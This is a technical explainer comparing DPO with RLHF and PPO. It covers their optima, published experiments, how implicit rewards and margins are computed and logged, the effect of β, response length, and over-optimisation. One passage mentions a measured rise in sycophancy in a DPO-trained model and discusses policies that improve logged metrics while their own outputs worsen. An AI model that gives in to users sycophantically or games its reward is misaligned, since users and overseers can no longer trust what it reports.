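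The loss allows all these policies, and which one training reaches depends on where it starts and how each gradient step changes the scores. If each of the three responses has its own adjustable score, and training starts at the reference model, a gradient step on a comparison of A with B doesn't change C's score. Training ends at about (0.304, 0.496, 0.200). That policy scores 1.20 on the objective, which is better than the reference model but below the optimum, because C keeps a probability of 0.2 instead of falling to 0.05. In a language model the responses share weights, so this example is only a rough guide. Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on a single pair and found that the probability of a response outside the pair rose noticeably when that response was similar in meaning to the chosen one.

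Unlike DPO, PPO samples responses from the policy, so a policy that often writes C incurs a KL penalty for it. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) use this to prove that every policy RLHF can reach from a dataset also minimises the DPO loss, but that RLHF cannot reach some of the policies that minimise it. Their counterexample gives the third response a reference probability of exactly zero, which a language model's output layer never produces, but the A, B, C example shows the same thing without that assumption. They also trained small networks on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight responses. In one case, DPO raised the probability of a response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though it was missing from the comparisons. The reward model also overrated some of the missing responses, but the KL penalty limited how much PPO exploited these errors.

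PPO's advantage here is limited, because the reward model wasn't trained on any comparisons with C either. If it happens to give C a reward of 3, the RLHF optimum gives C a probability of 0.53. Where comparisons are missing, RLHF relies on the reward model's extrapolation, and β determines how strongly the KL penalty limits the effect on the policy.

### Networks that can't represent the optimum

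So far the policy could take any distribution. Now suppose the network can only make B and C more or less likely together, by the same factor. Judges follow Bradley–Terry with rewards of 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, and β is 1. Comparisons of A with B raise the shared factor, and comparisons of A with C lower it. If both pairs are equally common, the two effects cancel and the policy doesn't change. If comparisons with C are four times as common as comparisons with B, the probability of B and C together falls from 0.50 to 0.36. Expected reward then falls from 1.10 to 1.07, even though the judgements are unlimited in number and fit the preference model perfectly.

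RLHF with an accurate reward model does better with the same restricted policy. B and C have an average reward of 1.2 under the reference model, compared with 1 for A, so the policy raises their combined probability to 0.55. Once the reward model is accurate, the number of comparisons of each kind does not affect the result.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) analyses this failure in general. In the notation used here, DPO minimises

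$$\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{r^*}(y,y') \,\|\, p_r(y,y')\big)$$

over the implicit rewards $r$ that the policy class can express. Here $r^*$ is the judges' reward, $p_r(y,y')$ is the Bradley–Terry preference between the two responses under the reward $r$, and $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of times the dataset compares them. If the class contains $r^*$ (up to a function of the prompt), every term can be zero at once and the counts don't matter. Otherwise the counts determine which comparisons the policy fits well and which it sacrifices.

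The comparison with RLHF also depends on what the reward model can represent. If it must also give B and C the same reward, RLHF makes the same compromise as DPO, and the two methods again reach the same policy. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum when the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards and the policy class contains the best policy. Developers usually build the reward model and the policy from the same network, but this doesn't guarantee that they can express the same rewards, because an ordinary reward model processes the whole response before it produces a number, while the implicit reward is a sum of log-ratios for individual tokens.

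### A disputed condition on the reference model

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that the two methods optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives the chosen response of every pair a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition fails when the reference model favours the rejected response too strongly for the reward difference, divided by β, to offset.

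For the three responses, the RLHF optimum at β = 4 is about (0.480, 0.370, 0.150). This policy makes A more likely than B although judges prefer B, so the proposed condition fails. Minimizing the DPO loss on the same judges' preferences requires B's implicit reward to be 1 above A's. At β = 4, this means raising the odds of B against A by a factor of $e^{0.25}$, from 0.60 to 0.77, which matches the RLHF optimum. As Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' proof predicts, both methods reach the same policy, even though it ranks the pair against the judges' preference.

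Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the RLHF policy ranks the rejected response higher in such cases, and describe this as the optimal trade-off between reward and KL penalty. Their contrast between RLHF and DPO depends on describing DPO as increasing the margin without limit. That description is accurate for pairs with unanimous labels, where the failure comes from the lack of a finite optimum, regardless of which response the reference model ranks higher. They are still right to warn that a low DPO loss doesn't show that the policy ranks pairs correctly, since the loss can fall while the policy still ranks the rejected response higher. Their remedy adds a constraint that forces the correct ranking, which also changes the RLHF objective.

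### The original experiments

All these results compare exact optima, and a training run may stop well short of one. The original DPO paper tests this fairly directly. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large to continue film reviews with positive sentiment, and a sentiment classifier both labelled the preference pairs and supplied the true reward. They did 22 runs across several methods, varied how tightly each run held the policy to the reference model, and measured reward and KL divergence every 100 steps. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence.

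DPO even outperformed a version of PPO that was given the classifier's true reward. Both methods had the same objective, and this version of PPO didn't have to learn a reward, while DPO had only comparisons to learn from. A better objective therefore can't explain the difference. Most likely, PPO was further from its optimum. The result is evidence about how easy each method was to train in 2023, on a small model with a simple reward.

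For summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, both methods started from the same fine-tuned GPT-J model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%, each at its best sampling temperature. DPO might have done better still, because β had barely been tuned. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, with a sampling error of about six percentage points in either direction for the 272 respondents. In the same comparison, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 47% of the time when prompted to choose the better summary, and 54% when also prompted to consider concision.

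The dialogue experiment is weaker evidence about PPO. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned Pythia-2.8B. As a rough stand-in for PPO, they instead sampled 128 responses and used the one a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well or better.

### DPO against a carefully tuned PPO

Xu and colleagues suspected that PPO's poor results came from poor settings. On APPS, a set of programming problems, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts after SFT, but only 18.0% after their first PPO run. Normalising the advantages, using much larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised the PPO score to 44.4%.

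They then compared the tuned PPO with DPO and with an iterated DPO, which trains on the policy's own responses, as the online variant in *Ministral 3* does. For code, they judged responses with program tests instead of the reward model.

| Task and model | Measure | SFT | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (HH-RLHF), Llama 2 7B | Score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
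| Safety (SafeRLHF), Llama 2 7B | Share of safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Introductory problems (APPS), Code Llama 34B | Solved within 5 attempts | 38.6% | not run | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Competition problems (CodeContests), Code Llama 34B | Solved by 10 programs chosen from 1,000 | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

In direct comparisons on the dialogue task, GPT-4 rated PPO's response better 42% of the time and DPO's better 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. PPO's lead over iterated DPO was smaller, at 36% to 28%. On the safety task, iterated DPO matched PPO's share of safe responses, but its responses were much less helpful.

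The safety experiments also show how much DPO depends on its starting model and data. When DPO started from a model trained only on general instructions, 55.4% of the resulting model's responses were safe. Fine-tuning the starting model on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised this to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and also removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8% but made the responses considerably less helpful. A comparison of DPO with PPO on this task could have come out quite differently depending on which of these DPO runs was used.

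The code results look the worst for DPO but are harder to interpret. On CodeContests, PPO learned from test results on programs it had written itself, whereas DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs in the dataset. The DPO model produced many meaningless code snippets, so its training had gone badly wrong, possibly because of likelihood displacement, in which the chosen responses themselves become less likely. The APPS comparison is fairer because iterated DPO learned mostly from the model's own programs, labelled by the same tests. It still did worse than the SFT model, but PPO didn't always beat SFT either. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, PPO scored 29.4% against SFT's 30.0%.

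### Why a reward model might help

Swamy and colleagues ask why published comparisons mostly favour online methods, which train on fresh responses from the policy, over training on a fixed dataset. This is puzzling because the reward model is trained on the preference data, so it can't contain more information about the judges than the data does, and sampling from the policy adds none.

They trained Pythia models on the Reddit summaries and used DPO as the optimiser in both the online and offline runs, so a difference between those runs can't be due to PPO's update rule. They also trained the reward models on the same data and from the same SFT checkpoint as offline DPO. Their results are evidence that several explanations are insufficient on their own, including better regularisation towards the reference model, a computational benefit of on-policy sampling, and the reward model's ability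 to learn from a wider range of data.

"All Roads Lead to Likelihood" suggests that online RLHF can outperform DPO because judging is often easier than writing. A rule for recognising a good summary can be simple, while a policy that writes one has to make hundreds of good choices in a row. With limited data, training a reward model may recover the simple rule, while DPO, which learns the policy directly, may reach a worse solution that fits the comparisons equally well. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. If this is right, the online advantage should shrink on tasks where writing is as easy as judging, and when there are enough comparisons to determine the policy directly. The paper presents this as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, and says that other factors are hard to rule out.

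### Fresh samples and repeated rounds

Kim and colleagues recommend iterated DPO because it improves coverage by comparing responses sampled from the policy itself. But the objective changes if each round uses the latest policy as its reference model. Suppose a first round on the three responses reaches (0.360, 0.587, 0.053) at β = 1. A second round with that policy as the reference gives (0.182, 0.808, 0.010), the same as a single round from the original reference model at β = 0.5. After $n$ rounds, the effective β is $1/n$. A PPO run with a fixed reference model and β = 1 is therefore the wrong comparison for several such rounds of DPO.

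Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study what happens when these loops continue. Their main theorems are about IPO, and they give a parallel analysis for DPO. When preferences follow a clear order and each round uses the latest policy as its reference, the policy eventually gives nearly all its probability to the top response. When preferences are cyclic, the policy can cycle forever among the responses, favouring each in turn. Keeping a fixed reference model, updating less aggressively and mixing in comparisons from a fixed source all make the loop more stable.

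The result of even a single round can depend heavily on sampling when preferences don't fit Bradley–Terry. Chen and colleagues prove that for some preferences with a perfectly clear order, IPO can rank the best response anywhere except last, depending on the sampling distribution.

The experiments tested the loops on preference tables built from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, with four responses per prompt. Among 118 cyclic tables, stronger feedback from the current policy led to larger oscillations, and among 4,924 tables with a consistent order it led to more concentrated policies. The experiments applied the update formula to tables and didn't train language models. The cycles also arose partly because the tables were built by picking a rating criterion at random for each pair of responses. The results support the theory's account of how the loops behave, but don't measure how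 often real training pipelines oscillate.

### How strong is the case for each method?

The best argument for treating DPO as equivalent to RLHF is that many apparent objections apply to both. A reward model also has to extrapolate to uncompared responses, and it also fits cyclic preferences badly. Two-stage training can't extract more information from the comparisons than they contain. PPO adds a difficult optimisation problem, as its 18.0% on APPS before tuning shows, and DPO did better in the 2023 experiments without much tuning. On dialogue and safety, fresh data removed much of DPO's deficit, so the fixed dataset may cause some of the problems people attribute to the loss.

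The argument against expecting DPO and RLHF to reach the same policy is that several of the required conditions usually fail together. A typical dataset has a few responses per prompt and often a single label per pair, and the network's weights are shared across all prompts. Each failure allows DPO to reach more policies that fit the comparisons but score badly on the objective. PPO penalises movement away from the reference policy on responses the current policy generates, and its reward model may generalise better than DPO's implicit reward. Xu and colleagues' experiments support this argument with models of up to 34 billion parameters, compared with up to 6 billion in the DPO paper.

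The equivalence between DPO and RLHF is sound as a theorem about their optima, but it is a poor predictor of whether two particular training runs will reach the same policy. The comparisons don't support a general ranking either, since which method does better depends on tuning, on where the responses come from and on the task.

### Carrying a finding from DPO to PPO

A finding about the mechanism of a DPO-trained model can be extended to PPO-trained models only where a direct comparison or the training conditions support it. The shared objective alone isn't enough. The relevant conditions are whether the preference comparisons cover the responses the policy generates, how many labels each pair has, whether the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, and how far each run was from its optimum.

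Blank and colleagues measured a rise in sycophancy in OLMo-3-7B. If the rise comes from the difference between the models that wrote the chosen and rejected responses, a reward model trained on the same pairs would learn from that difference too, so it is reasonable to expect some drift towards sycophancy after PPO as well. But the pairs contain so few examples of users pushing back that the reward model's score for giving in depends on how it generalises, so the rise might be larger or smaller with PPO.

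The five conditions concern output probabilities, and two networks can produce the same probabilities by different computations. So even when all five hold, showing that PPO-trained models share a DPO-trained model's attention heads or steering directions requires examining a PPO-trained model.

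## Computing the implicit reward and the margin

The DPO loss for a preference pair depends on the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference model. Each response has a log-ratio, which is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. The margin is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's, with the result multiplied by β. It is harder to interpret than to compute, because several other quantities are also called "margin", and a model with a large margin can still assign the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one or generate poor responses.

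### From token probabilities to the loss

We run the prompt and the chosen response through the policy and add up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. We do the same for the rejected response, then repeat both calculations with the reference model. Because the reference model is frozen, we can compute its log-probabilities once before training and store them, which, according to Lambert, halves peak memory use.

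The implicit reward is the policy's log-probability of the response minus the reference model's, multiplied by β. The table shows this calculation for a pair of 100-token responses at β = 0.1.

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reference log-probability | −120 | −110 |
| Policy log-probability after training | −107.5 | −122.5 |
| Difference | +12.5 | −12.5 |
| Implicit reward at β = 0.1 | +1.25 | −1.25 |

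The margin is 1.25 + 1.25 = 2.5, and the loss is −log σ(2.5), about 0.079, down from 0.693 before training. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a margin of 2.5 corresponds to a 92% probability that a judge picks the chosen response. The chosen response has become about 270,000 times as likely, which over 100 tokens is an average increase of about 13% in each token's probability.

We can also subtract in the other order. The log-probability gap is −10 in the reference model and +15 in the policy, so the margin is again 0.1 × (15 + 10) = 2.5. The original implementation, which Lambert reproduces, computes it this way.

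The sums should include only response tokens. If the code sums log-probabilities, including the prompt distorts the two implicit rewards but doesn't change the margin or the loss, because the prompt has the same log-probability before both responses and cancels. This makes the mistake less harmful than Roitman (2026) suggests in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, where he warns that including the prompt makes the model optimise the prompt's likelihood. If the code averages log-probabilities over tokens instead, the prompt no longer cancels when the responses differ in length.

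### What training libraries log

TRL is a widely used open-source library for post-training. Its DPO documentation, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, defines the logged metrics. For a batch containing only the pair above, the metrics would have the following values.

| Logged name | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `rewards/chosen` | Average implicit reward of the chosen responses | 1.25 |
| `rewards/rejected` | Average implicit reward of the rejected responses | −1.25 |
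| `rewards/margins` | Average margin | 2.5 |
| `rewards/accuracies` | Reward accuracy | 1 |
| `logps/chosen` | Policy's log-probability of the chosen responses | −107.5 if summed over tokens |
| `logps/rejected` | Policy's log-probability of the rejected responses | −122.5 if summed over tokens |
| `loss` | Average DPO loss | 0.079 |

The documentation describes `logps/chosen` as the average log-probability of the tokens in the chosen completion, which could mean a sum for each response or a mean per token. You can tell which by evaluating on a fixed set of pairs before training, when the policy still equals the reference model, and again later. If the metric is a sum, β times its change equals `rewards/chosen` at the later evaluation. If it is a mean, the change is smaller by a factor of roughly the response length.

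The ranking accuracy is the fraction of pairs that the policy ranks correctly, so computing it requires the log-probabilities of each pair. None of these metrics is the ranking accuracy, and subtracting `logps/rejected` from `logps/chosen` gives only an average gap (if both are sums). The average margin can also mislead. If one pair in ten has a margin of 10 and the other nine have −0.5, the average is 0.55, but the reward accuracy is only 10%.

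If the loss at the start of training isn't 0.693, the code has probably loaded the wrong reference model or processes the two models' inputs differently. Reward accuracy means little at this point because it depends on how ties are counted. Hugging Face counts a pair as correct only if the chosen reward is strictly higher, so accuracy starts at 0, while other definitions count a tie as half and start at 0.5.

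Two settings can change the logged margin even if the policy stays the same. The first is synchronisation of the reference model with the policy. If it is turned on, TRL by default replaces the reference model every 512 steps with a mixture of 60% policy and 40% old reference, so the margin is then measured against a different model. The second is the maximum sequence length. TRL cuts sequences to 1,024 tokens by default, keeping the start. If a prompt takes up 900 tokens, only the first 124 tokens of each response count towards the margin.

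Logged rewards, margins and losses can be inconsistent, so they are worth checking against each other. An example log in Thinking Machines' *DPO guide* lists an average chosen reward of 0.0536 and an average rejected reward of 0.0322. The difference is about 0.021, but the log gives the margin as 0.0021, a tenth of that. The logged loss is 0.6838, and an average margin of 0.0021 can't produce an average loss below 0.692. Multiplying the margin by β = 0.1 a second time would explain the discrepancy. Comparing the logged margin directly with one from TRL would then give an error of a factor of ten.

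### Other quantities called a margin

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) uses "margin" for the difference between the log-ratios before multiplying by β, and so does Roitman. This difference is 25 for the pair above. Example code in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* calls it `delta`. Other writers use "margin" for the log-probability gap, which leaves out both β and the reference model.

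SimPO, a variant of DPO that Meng, Xia and Chen proposed in 2024, also works without a reference model. It uses the average log-probability per token of each response. In Kruzhilov's notation, its loss is −log σ(β*m* − γ), where *m* is the chosen response's average minus the rejected response's, and γ is an offset. The loss is below log 2 only when β*m* is greater than γ.

The difference between two scores from an external reward model doesn't depend on the policy's probabilities, and its scale varies from one reward model to the next. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides such differences by the standard deviation of the rewards before comparing models. It also reports absolute margins, which are positive even for a pair that the reward model gets wrong, because they are calculated without regard to which response the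 judge preferred.

A second pair shows how far these quantities can diverge. The chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 50. Training moves the log-probability of the chosen response from its reference value of −150 to −140, and that of the rejected response from −110 to −125. The implicit rewards are +1.0 and −1.5, so the margin is again 2.5.

| Quantity | First pair | Second pair |
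|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Margin before multiplying by β | 25 | 25 |
| Log-probability gap | +15 | −15 |
| Per-token gap, as in SimPO | +0.15 | +1.10 |
| External score difference | needs a separate model | needs a separate model |

### A positive margin with the wrong ranking

In the second pair, the policy still gives the rejected response about 3.3 million times the probability of the chosen one. The margin is positive because it only measures change relative to the reference model, and training has narrowed the log-probability gap from 40 to 15. We can't tell from the margin whether the chosen response became more likely, since log-ratios of −5 for the chosen response and −30 for the rejected one would also give 2.5.

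The exact relationship is

$$\text{log-probability gap of the policy} = \text{log-probability gap of the reference model} + \frac{\text{margin}}{\beta}$$

For the second pair, the reference model's gap is −40, so at β = 0.1 the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the margin exceeds 4. Training pushes the margin that far only weakly, because each pair's gradient is weighted by σ(−margin), which falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.076 at a margin of 2.5. Raising the margin from 2.5 to 4 would lower the loss only from 0.079 to 0.018.

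Reward accuracy on these two pairs is 100%, and ranking accuracy is 50%. Anyone reporting that a DPO model "prefers the chosen response" in some share of cases therefore has to specify which accuracy they mean. In Roitman's worked example, the chosen response's log-probability rises from −16.1 to −15.3 and the rejected one's falls from −12.5 to −12.8, giving a margin of 0.11 at β = 0.1. He comments that the model barely prefers the chosen response. The implicit reward is slightly higher for the chosen response, but the policy gives the rejected response about 12 times the probability.

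Ranking accuracy, too, depends on more than quality. The reference model may have ranked most pairs correctly before DPO, so we need its ranking accuracy as a baseline. Length also affects the ranking. In the second pair, the chosen response is less likely than the rejected one as a whole but more likely per token. Even the optimal policy for the judges' rewards can rank a pair wrongly if the reference model favoured the rejected response strongly enough, as the comparison with RLHF showed.

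### Which way β works

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Suppose judges prefer one response 92% of the time, so the best margin for the pair is 2.5. To produce this margin, the two log-ratios have to differ by 25 at β = 0.1 but by only 5 at β = 0.5. Hugging Face describes a higher β as allowing less deviation and sets the default to 0.1. An earlier version of its *DPO Trainer* gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range.

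Some sources reverse the effect of β. Roitman writes that with a large β the "policy moves aggressively" and with a small one it stays close to the reference model, though his table of recommended values in the same chapter correctly lists 0.01 as very aggressive and 0.5 as very conservative. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which proposes setting β separately for each pair, also reverses the effect, associating smaller values with tighter anchoring to the reference model. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) gets the direction right in its account of β-DPO, a method that raises β on batches whose average margin is above a threshold in order to train on them more conservatively.

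The confusion has an understandable source. β also multiplies the gradient. If Δ is the margin before multiplying by β, the derivative of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\beta \Delta)$$

At the start of training, Δ is zero and the derivative is −β/2, so halving β halves the first gradient. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at a fixed learning rate, the first step is also half as large, but the optimum is further from the reference model. Whether the policy ends up closer to the reference model depends on how long training runs and when it effectively stops.

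Kruzhilov tested this by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, using SGD with a learning rate of 0.0002 and five random seeds. The initial gradient was proportional to β to within about 2% over a 20-fold range. At the smallest values of β, 0.0005 and 0.001, the policy hardly changed. The policy's final KL divergence from the reference model peaked at 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and was 0.54 at β = 0.01.

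To explain the peak, Kruzhilov assumes that training on a pair effectively stops once the derivative falls below some tolerance τ. Setting βσ(−βΔ) equal to τ gives

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

for β above 2τ. Below that, the gradient is already too small at the start and the policy stays where it is. The distance is greatest at β ≈ 4.6τ and then declines. With τ at about 0.0006, the predicted Δ at β = 0.01 is roughly two thirds of its value at 0.002. Kruzhilov estimated τ from the same runs, so the location of the peak isn't an independent test, but the measured curve does have the predicted shape.

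These values of β are far below the usual 0.1. Above the peak, a larger β kept the policy closer to the reference model, up to 0.3, the highest value tested. AdamW, the optimiser that most developers use, also rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradient, which cancels much of the factor β. Kruzhilov still found weak updates at very small β with AdamW on two other datasets. So the standard reading of β is right for ordinary settings, but lowering β a great deal without raising the learning rate may keep the policy closer to the reference model.

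The loss depends only on the product of β and Δ, so a run at β = 0.1 with Δ = 25 on a pair and a run at β = 0.5 with Δ = 5 on the same pair both have a loss of 0.079, although the first policy has moved five times as far. In some of Kruzhilov's sweeps, runs with nearly identical training and validation loss curves differed several-fold in KL divergence. Dividing each run's margin by its β allows comparison between runs with different values of β.

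### Response length

Because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, small shifts add up in long responses. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in a certain style by 0.05, in chosen and rejected responses alike. The log-ratio rises by 25 for a 500-token response and by 2.5 for a 50-token response. At β = 0.1, the pair has a margin of +2.25 if the long response is the chosen one and −2.25 if it is the rejected one, even though the model has learned nothing about which response is better.

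When most chosen responses are longer than the rejected ones, a general shift of this kind raises the reward accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues describe the link between reward and length as a recurring problem in RLHF and DPO. A simple check is to compute the margin separately for pairs whose responses have similar lengths.

Roitman has a different concern, that the unnormalised loss favours short responses because each extra token lowers the log-probability. The log-probability gap does favour short responses for this reason, but the margin also subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities, which contain the same penalty. The margin is therefore zero before training, whatever the lengths of the two responses, and any length effect in it comes from what training changed.

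TRL includes a variant of the loss, `sigmoid_norm`, that divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens, an idea TRL credits to SimPO. In the uniform-shift example, both responses would then gain 0.05 and the margin would be zero. But this loss is a different objective, so the derivation of the optimal policy from the Bradley–Terry model no longer applies directly.

### Splitting the reward among tokens

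The sum also lets us assign each token a share of the implicit reward. In the egg example, the probability of "Six minutes." rose from 0.09 to 0.27. Suppose the probability of its first token rose from 0.2 to 0.6 while those of the other two stayed at 0.9 and 0.5. At β = 0.1, the first token's share is 0.1 × log 3, about 0.11, and the other two tokens' shares are 0. *From r to Q\** (2024) develops this token-level reading of DPO.

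What a share means follows from the formula for the optimal policy. In the three-response example (reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, rewards 1, 2 and 0, β = 1), the soft value before any token is about 1.33. Now suppose A and B begin with the same token and C with a different one. After the shared token only A and B remain possible, and the soft value is

$$\log \frac{0.5\,e^{1} + 0.3\,e^{2}}{0.8} \approx 1.50$$

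The optimal policy's log-ratio for this token is the increase in soft value, 1.50 − 1.33 = 0.17. If the response then continues as B, the value rises from 1.50 to B's reward of 2, which adds 0.50. The total, 0.67, is B's implicit reward from the derivation. If the response continues as A, the value falls by 0.50 and the total is −0.33.

A token's share therefore measures how much it improves the response's prospects, given everything that could still follow. A token can have a high share because it allows good continuations, even if it adds nothing useful by itself. This limits what we can conclude from a heat map of token rewards. The preference data has no labels for individual tokens, and the loss depends on each response's total reward, not on how it is divided among tokens. A trained model's shares describe the policy's own implicit reward, which may differ from the judges' reward, and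 two policies with the same margin on a pair can divide it quite differently.

### Implicit rewards on unseen responses

If the implicit reward is a good reward model, it should also pick out the better response in new pairs. Razin and colleagues compared the implicit reward with an explicit reward model trained from the same language model, on the same data and with the same loss. The only difference was that the explicit model computed its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response.

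They trained both kinds from six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using three random seeds. They trained one set on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and another on RewardMATH, which contains solutions to math problems. The table gives average accuracy on held-out pairs.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
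| UltraFeedback | Same dataset, responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

After training on mathematics, the implicit reward had near-perfect accuracy on the same dataset but was close to chance on mathematics from elsewhere. Razin and colleagues attribute such failures to a dependence on the specific tokens in the training responses. For example, suppose every response is a single token and training changes only the output layer. A gradient step on a pair raises the chosen token's score, lowers the rejected token's score, and leaves all other scores unchanged. Two tokens that never occurred in training keep the same relative probability on every prompt, so their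 implicit rewards stay equal and accuracy on them is exactly 50%. An explicit reward model instead learns a direction in the network's representation space, so it can score unfamiliar tokens if their representations resemble those of familiar ones.

The implicit reward can rank longer responses less accurately than guessing would. Raising the probability of "Yes" at some position lowers the probability of other words that fit there, such as "Sure". A paraphrase of a chosen response can then lose reward while a paraphrase of a rejected one gains it. Razin and colleagues tested this in a controlled experiment that asked models whether they agreed with various statements. Four hand-written agreeing responses served as chosen and four disagreeing ones as rejected. The implicit reward ranked these responses perfectly on new prompts, but its accuracy on paraphrases was 2%, compared with 100% for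 the explicit reward model.

Training on only eight responses makes it easy for a model to learn their wording, so the 2% result shows that this failure is possible, not that it is common. The UltraFeedback results are a better guide to ordinary DPO. The gap there was about 11 percentage points on the original responses and 6 on the rewritten ones. The implicit reward did about 10 points better on mathematics and code, which is evidence against any general claim that implicit rewards generalise badly. Razin and colleagues do not explain this advantage. Still, high reward accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source is weak evidence that a model has learned what makes a response good. Paraphrasing those responses and recomputing the margins is a simple way to test how much of that accuracy depends on wording.

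### Judging a response and writing one

The same experiments help answer whether an implicit reward ranks responses poorly because the same network also has to learn to write good ones. This idea extends a suggestion by Swamy and colleagues, discussed in the comparison with RLHF, that DPO does worse than online methods because judging responses is often easier than writing them.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is generally hard. They trained Pythia-1B on pairs of a correct and an incorrect route. The implicit reward was higher for the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model. When prompted to produce routes, the same policy generated no correct ones.

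To give every correct response a margin of 0.1 over every incorrect one at β = 0.1, the policy needs to make correct responses at most *e* (about 2.7) times as likely as before. If the reference model produces a correct route once in a billion attempts, the policy can therefore distinguish correct from incorrect routes perfectly and still almost never write a correct one. So the need to learn to write correct routes doesn't explain the low reward accuracy, although, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge, the difficulty of writing them may still explain differences between policies trained with DPO and RLHF.

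Reward accuracy measures how a DPO model scores supplied responses, not the quality of the responses it generates, so it can be 99% for a model that fails at the task every time.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means continuing to raise a proxy for quality after quality has stopped improving. In PPO the proxy is the learned reward, computed on the policy's own responses. In DPO it is the implicit reward, which training computes only on responses in the dataset. The policy's own responses can therefore get worse while every logged metric improves.

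The earlier pair of policies is an extreme case. They have the same loss when judges compare only A with B, although one of them gives C, the worst response, nine times out of ten. Both also have perfect reward accuracy and ranking accuracy on this comparison, but their KL divergences from the reference model are 0.21 for the optimal policy and 1.18 for the one that favours C. For a language model, one can estimate this divergence by sampling responses from the policy and averaging their log-ratios, without the factor β.

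A large KL divergence means the policy has moved far from the reference model, but it doesn't show whether the policy has improved. Lambert describes β as the setting that balances DPO against over-optimisation. The best value depends on the model and the data, so choosing it requires testing the policy's own responses at several values.

Lamparth and colleagues (2026) show why more thorough testing on a fixed set of responses can't replace this. They study attempts to remove one bias from a reward, such as a preference for long responses. On a fixed set, a correction can produce the same scores whether it succeeds, shifts the bias onto another feature or makes the policy worse. They prove this for every such score, including ranking accuracy and win rate, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of each response. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with the evidence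 needed to distinguish these outcomes.

In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a reward model with an added penalty for length. The responses became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident. Accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions and stayed the same on a multiple-choice test. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm related to PPO, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in DPO. But they also prove that testing on the policy's own responses while tracking several features can separate the outcomes, and this proof covers DPO too.

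The same approach can detect over-optimisation in an ordinary DPO run. The experimenter saves several checkpoints, samples responses from each to prompts outside the training data, and scores them by a standard not used to make the preference labels, recording the KL divergence, response length and expressed confidence alongside the scores. If the scores peak and then fall while the held-out margin keeps rising, the run has over-optimised its implicit reward, and the checkpoint with the largest margin is the wrong one to choose.

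## Following the margin through training

Every pair has a margin of zero at the start of DPO, and training usually raises it. The gradient of the loss determines how fast the margin grows, whether it stops growing, and which pairs influence the model most.

### The two factors of the gradient

For one pair with margin $m$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so the margin depends on the parameters $\theta$ only through the policy's two log-probabilities. Its gradient is β times the difference between theirs. By the chain rule,

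$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Training moves the parameters against this gradient. The bracket gives the direction, which combines raising the chosen response's log-probability with lowering the rejected one's. The factor in front, $\beta\sigma(-m)$, weights the pair. The reference model doesn't appear in the bracket, so it affects a step only through this weight.

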